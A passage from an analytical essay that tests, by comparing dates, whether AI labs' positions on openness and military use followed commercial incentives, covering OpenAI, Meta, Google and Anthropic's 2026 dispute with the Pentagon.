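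The lack of candour was real but limited. OpenAI promised only to encourage publication in its launch announcement, Brockman readily qualified that promise to *Wired*, and OpenAI said in its Charter that it expected to publish less. Altman's "anything the group develops" is the hardest statement to defend, given what he had written to Musk in November. Sutskever was more open about the convenient reason for secrecy than about his earlier one. He shared his view of secrecy with three colleagues in 2016, when he had no financial incentive to favour it. In 2023 secrecy suited OpenAI's business, and he told two news outlets and a Stanford audience that competition was the main reason for it.

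### The open-weight models of 2025

Sutskever told The Verge that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a powerful model whose weights anyone could download. On January 31, less than two years after Sutskever's remark, Altman took the opposite view, saying OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about how open it was with its technology (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'*, 2025). Sutskever had left OpenAI by then. In August the company released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

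The incentive came first this time as well. According to Fortune (2025), Altman had conceded that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, saw the plan for an open model as an admission that value was moving from the models to the applications companies build on them. An open model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want ChatGPT or its paid interface. Rao's company benefits if customers believe this, but his explanation fits the timing.

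OpenAI had expressed support for openness before DeepSeek's release. In its submission of March 2024, ten months earlier, it called open weights and paid access "tools for achieving beneficial AI", and pointed out that it had released the weights of an image model and a speech model. But a lab could cite that statement in support of either policy, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI already favoured opening its language models. OpenAI also wrote in the submission that it did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky, which makes it harder to attribute the years of closed weights mainly to danger. An internal proposal from 2024 to release a language model, with the arguments for and against, would be much better evidence that DeepSeek only hastened a decision OpenAI was already close to making.

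## Military work at several labs

Even a complete archive from OpenAI could not show what its leaders would have believed if Microsoft had never invested or DeepSeek had released nothing. Comparing several labs that met the same incentive at different dates comes closer to an experiment, because each lab gives some idea of what the others might have done without that incentive. Defence work looks like a good subject for such a comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their rules on military use between January 2024 and February 2025, while the Pentagon was trying to work with the whole industry.

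### What a comparison can show

Suppose Pellworth has two rivals, Corrant and Oldmere, which also test every model for six months. In January 2024 researchers publish a tool that finds most faults in two days. A phone maker calls Pellworth in February 2024, another calls Corrant in January 2025, and nobody calls Oldmere. If all three labs cut their tests in the spring of 2024, the tool probably persuaded them, since two of them had no customer. If Pellworth cuts its tests in 2024, Corrant in 2025 and Oldmere never, the customers are the better explanation.

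Coincidence becomes less likely with each additional lab that changes its rule soon after a customer first calls. If a lab changes its rule at a random moment within two years, the chance that it does so in the three months after that call is 3/24, or one in eight. For three labs acting independently, the chance that all of them do so is one in 512.

That calculation fails if the labs copy each other. If phone makers call all three in the same month, and Corrant and Oldmere follow Pellworth, the three changes amount to one decision, and the chance of coincidence is back to one in eight. Copying can also hide a customer's influence. Oldmere, which has no customers, may cut its tests because Pellworth has made short tests respectable. An observer will then credit the tool for Oldmere's change, although a contract led to it.

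The comparison also assumes that the labs began with similar rules, faced incentives of similar size and did not win customers because their views already matched the customers'. A lab without a contract must also not have been hoping for one. The assumption about similar rules is false for defence work, because the four labs had forbidden different things.

### OpenAI's ban and Microsoft's customers

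In the spring of 2023, OpenAI's usage policy banned use for "military and warfare" and "high risk government decision-making". US intelligence officials were already interested in the company's products. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) quotes the CIA's director of AI from that February and an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency from March. The agency analyses maps and satellite photos for the military, and its official said that "we're all looking at ChatGPT". When the reporters asked whether OpenAI would enforce its ban against such an agency, a spokesperson sent them a link to the policy.

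In June 2023, Microsoft offered OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3 to government customers of its Azure cloud service. An official at the Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, confirmed to Bloomberg that the center would experiment with the models (*Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies*, 2023). A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed the work with Microsoft to DefenseScoop (*AI models will soon be trained with data from Pentagon's technical information*).

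Almost three years later, Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relayed a *Wired* story, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with the models in 2023. The older reports, written before OpenAI's military work became a scandal, support most of this. But they describe a plan, so the claim that the tests took place still depends on *Wired*'s sources. "Workaround" implies an attempt to evade the ban, which nobody has shown. The centre is essentially a research library, and Microsoft announced its offer publicly and told *Wired* that its own terms of service governed the product. Still, anyone at OpenAI who read the news knew by June 2023 that the company's largest investor was supplying OpenAI's models to the Pentagon.

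On August 9, 2023, DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, announced a contest to build systems that find and fix flaws in software. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to help, and OpenAI did so while it still banned military use.

OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy on January 10, 2024, and kept a ban on developing or using weapons. It did not announce the change, but The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported it two days later. A spokesperson first said the rewrite would make the policy clearer and more readable. He later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as the DARPA project. In a statement in Verdict, the company said it had been unclear whether the old rule allowed such work. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, gave a similar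 explanation in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024).

OpenAI claimed that its old rule had banned more than it objected to, not that its view had changed. This may be true, since people who want to repair open-source software could honestly find a blanket ban clumsy. But the company could have said so when reporters asked in May 2023, and no earlier statement to that effect has come to light. It could also have solved the DARPA problem by adding an exception for cybersecurity instead of deleting the whole phrase. On the available dates, OpenAI fails the sequence test because the officials' interest, Microsoft's offer and the DARPA project all came before any record of the new position.

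The date of OpenAI's first military sale depends on whether resale counts. In a document dated September 30, 2024, US Africa Command justified buying Azure services that included OpenAI's tools, for less than $15 million. The Intercept obtained the document and reported on it in *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024). OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with the command. Fortune (2024) observed that a lab's defence work can be hard to see when a partner is the main contractor. OpenAI announced its first direct Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, in June 2025.

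### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google had the oldest rule. After thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon project in 2018, it published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The promise therefore allowed defence contracts, which earned Google hundreds of millions of dollars in the following years, according to Semafor. In December 2022 it became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

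On February 4, 2025, Google dropped the promise about weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in a company post that nations were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Five months later Google received a Pentagon contract, also worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes.

Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, but when the company released Llama 2 in July 2023, its terms of use prohibited military applications. On November 4, 2024, Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, arguing that this would serve American security and help the United States keep its lead over China. A few days earlier, news reports had said that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model. This gave Meta a reasonable argument for the change, since the ban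 evidently restricted only people who chose to follow it.

But on the day Meta announced the exception, the contractor Scale AI presented a version of Llama that it had adapted for national security work. Scale AI must have begun building it while the public ban was still in place, presumably with Meta's permission. Meta gives Llama away, so money is a less direct incentive for Meta than for the other labs. It still stood to gain goodwill in Washington, and in May 2025 it announced that it would develop headsets for soldiers with the defence company Anduril.

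Anthropic never had a ban on military use as broad as OpenAI's first one. In June 2024 it published exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for work such as analysing foreign intelligence, but it kept its limits on designing weapons and on domestic surveillance. That November it agreed with Amazon and Palantir, a data company with many military customers, to supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies. It signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

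### The dates side by side

| Lab | Old rule | Change | Stated reason | Earliest known defence work or tests | First direct Pentagon AI contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use | January 10, 2024: drops the phrase, keeps a weapons ban | Clarity; useful work such as cybersecurity | June 2023, through Microsoft; August 2023, with DARPA | June 2025 |
| Anthropic | General limits, no exception for governments | June 2024: exceptions for selected agencies | Useful government work within limits | August 2023, with DARPA | July 2025 |
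| Meta | No military use of Llama | November 4, 2024: exception for US agencies and contractors | American security; competition with China | Before November 2024, through Scale AI | None in the 2025 round |
| Google | No AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | February 4, 2025: drops the promise | Global competition; democracies should lead | 2018 at the latest | July 2025, after earlier cloud work |

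OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all changed their rules before they signed the 2025 contracts, but this order is almost worthless as evidence of why they changed them. A company that bans a kind of work normally has to lift the ban before it signs a contract for it, whether the customer or a new conviction persuaded it. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is therefore close to 1.

The comparison needs contracts that arrive at different dates, but the Pentagon awarded these within about a month of each other. OpenAI changed its rules 17 months before its award, Anthropic 13 months before and Google 5. This counts against the idea that each lab acted only to win its 2025 contract, since OpenAI would have moved remarkably early. The labs may still have been responding to general military demand, which officials had been expressing since early 2023.

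DARPA's announcement is a better shared date because it involved three of the four labs. They changed their rules 5, 10 and 18 months later. Google's principles already allowed cyber defence, so the project did not require Google to change them, but it clearly conflicted with OpenAI's ban on all military use. This fits OpenAI's own account of why it acted, and it means that a specific piece of Pentagon work preceded the new rule and helped to cause it.

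Another cluster follows October 24, 2024, when the White House directed the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. OpenAI published its approach to national security the same day, Meta made its exception eleven days later, and Anthropic announced its agreement with Palantir three days after that. A shared event should produce this kind of bunching, but the directive gave the labs both an argument for helping and a promise of customers, so it is a common cause of the new views and the new incentive.

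### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

The best contrast came in 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to give up a position it had already stated. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeal court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and that Anthropic refused on February 26. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but would not lift its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

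Anthropic publicly stated limits on weapons and domestic surveillance in June 2024, 20 months before Hegseth's ultimatum, so it did not invent its objections in response. On the day of the meeting, it also published the policy that dropped its promise to pause training, citing competition. Two days later, it kept its limits on weapons and surveillance despite a direct threat. The sequence test has to apply to one belief at a time, because a general verdict on whether Anthropic bends to incentives would be wrong about one of these two commitments.

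The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said, but not proof. The contract was worth about 0.05% of the company's $380 billion valuation that month. Refusing also had benefits. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic's stand was popular with its employees, and that rivals could use Google's quick acceptance of the military's terms to recruit people who objected to those terms. More serious consequences followed. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government had normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but it kept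 the bans.

OpenAI's conduct in the same week shows how quickly labs react to one another. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI would also refuse mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, while he still sought a Pentagon deal. OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks on February 27 and announced it hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Altman later admitted that the timing looked "opportunistic and sloppy". His memo isn't independent evidence that the industry had reached the same view, because he wrote it in response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

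Accounts differ on what OpenAI obtained. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, the company said its deal had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI work. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, told The Intercept (2026) that he had no confidence in the contract's language. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the deal permits any use the government considers legal. The Intercept also obtained a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. The government's lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, but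 later said it was not the final one and promised to supply the correct text.

Public policies have also become a poorer guide to what labs allow. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) still forbade all users to develop, buy or use weapons, including conventional ones, with its services. Months earlier, the company had signed an agreement to build prototypes for purposes that included "warfighting". Special terms in a contract can permit what the public rules forbid, so an investigator needs the dates of both.

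### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one of the designations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because the Pentagon had wanted to make a public example of the company. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but those intentions did not help its case.

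On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On November 18, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

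The Pentagon has replaced Claude for much of its work. On May 1 it signed agreements for classified networks with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On November 20, the day after Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, repeated on television that the company was a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are wider than the two bans in the court's opinion. The opinion is the better guide to the contract, because Michael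 was defending his department's decision in an interview.

OpenAI has since put its own limits in writing. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that principles OpenAI published on July 8 prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These limits resemble the red lines that led to Anthropic's exclusion. Either the Pentagon objects less to the limits than to who enforces them, or OpenAI's wording allows it to do more.

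Anthropic's supporters have used timing as evidence against the Pentagon. In October, 17 former national security officials told the court that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes them calling "conclusion first and justification later" the "hallmark of pretext". The officials say the law required the Pentagon to assess the danger and document its reasons before acting. A missing early record is therefore stronger evidence here than at a lab, since an ordinary company may form an honest belief and write it down later. Hegseth's January directive doesn't fill the gap, because it shows that he disliked contractual limits, not that he thought Claude dangerous. The Pentagon also continued to use Claude in the Iran war after the talks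 collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, although replacing software during a war takes time.

### World events or customers

Google and Meta justified their new rules by citing competition between nations. Semafor similarly wrote in January 2024 that tension with China and the war in Ukraine had removed many Silicon Valley entrepreneurs' qualms about military work. This explanation is plausible, because many people with no defence contracts also concluded from the invasion of Ukraine that democracies need better weapons.

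The dates fit this explanation less well than the labs suggest. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, yet Meta released Llama 2 with a military ban 17 months later, and OpenAI kept its ban for almost two years after the invasion. Opinions can change slowly, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI changed its policy in January 2024. At the time, OpenAI talked about readability and cybersecurity. It published its statement about democratic values and national security nine months later, on the day of the White House directive. In February 2026, Anthropic refused terms that Google had accepted, although both companies were responding to the same wars and dealing with the same customer.

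The contract explanation has a weakness too, because the contracts were small. Google's parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so even the full $200 million would have been less than 0.06% of one year's sales. Nobody at Google needed to abandon a principle for that amount. Future government business and good relations with Washington are more plausible motives, but both incentives existed all along, so the sequence test is of little use in assessing them.

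Both explanations are probably partly right. ChatGPT made language models useful to armed forces, so bans that had cost the labs almost nothing in 2022 became expensive in 2023, while events abroad made it easier to drop the bans without disgrace. For OpenAI, the evidence somewhat favours customers as the explanation, since the company cited a Pentagon project as a reason for its new rule. For Meta and Google, the public dates favour neither explanation. Anthropic's refusal shows that neither pressure decided what every lab did.

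A few private dates would separate the explanations better:

- **OpenAI:** the first draft of the policy without "military and warfare", and the first conversations with DARPA and with Microsoft about defence customers.
- **Anthropic:** the first request from an agency that led to the exceptions of June 2024.
- **Meta:** the day it first allowed a contractor to adapt Llama for defence, which could show that the permission came before the news about Chinese researchers.
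- **Google:** the first draft of the new principles, and its first discussion of the work that became the 2025 contract.

An investigator could then compare the date a customer first approached each lab with the date the lab first drafted a new rule. Suppose customers first approached four labs in March 2023, September 2023, February 2024 and August 2024. If each lab drafted its new rule about two months after it was approached, the customers are the likely cause. If all four wrote their drafts in November 2024, a shared event or copying is more likely, and the investigator would need the labs' internal messages to find out whether they were discussing the war, the White House or the other labs.
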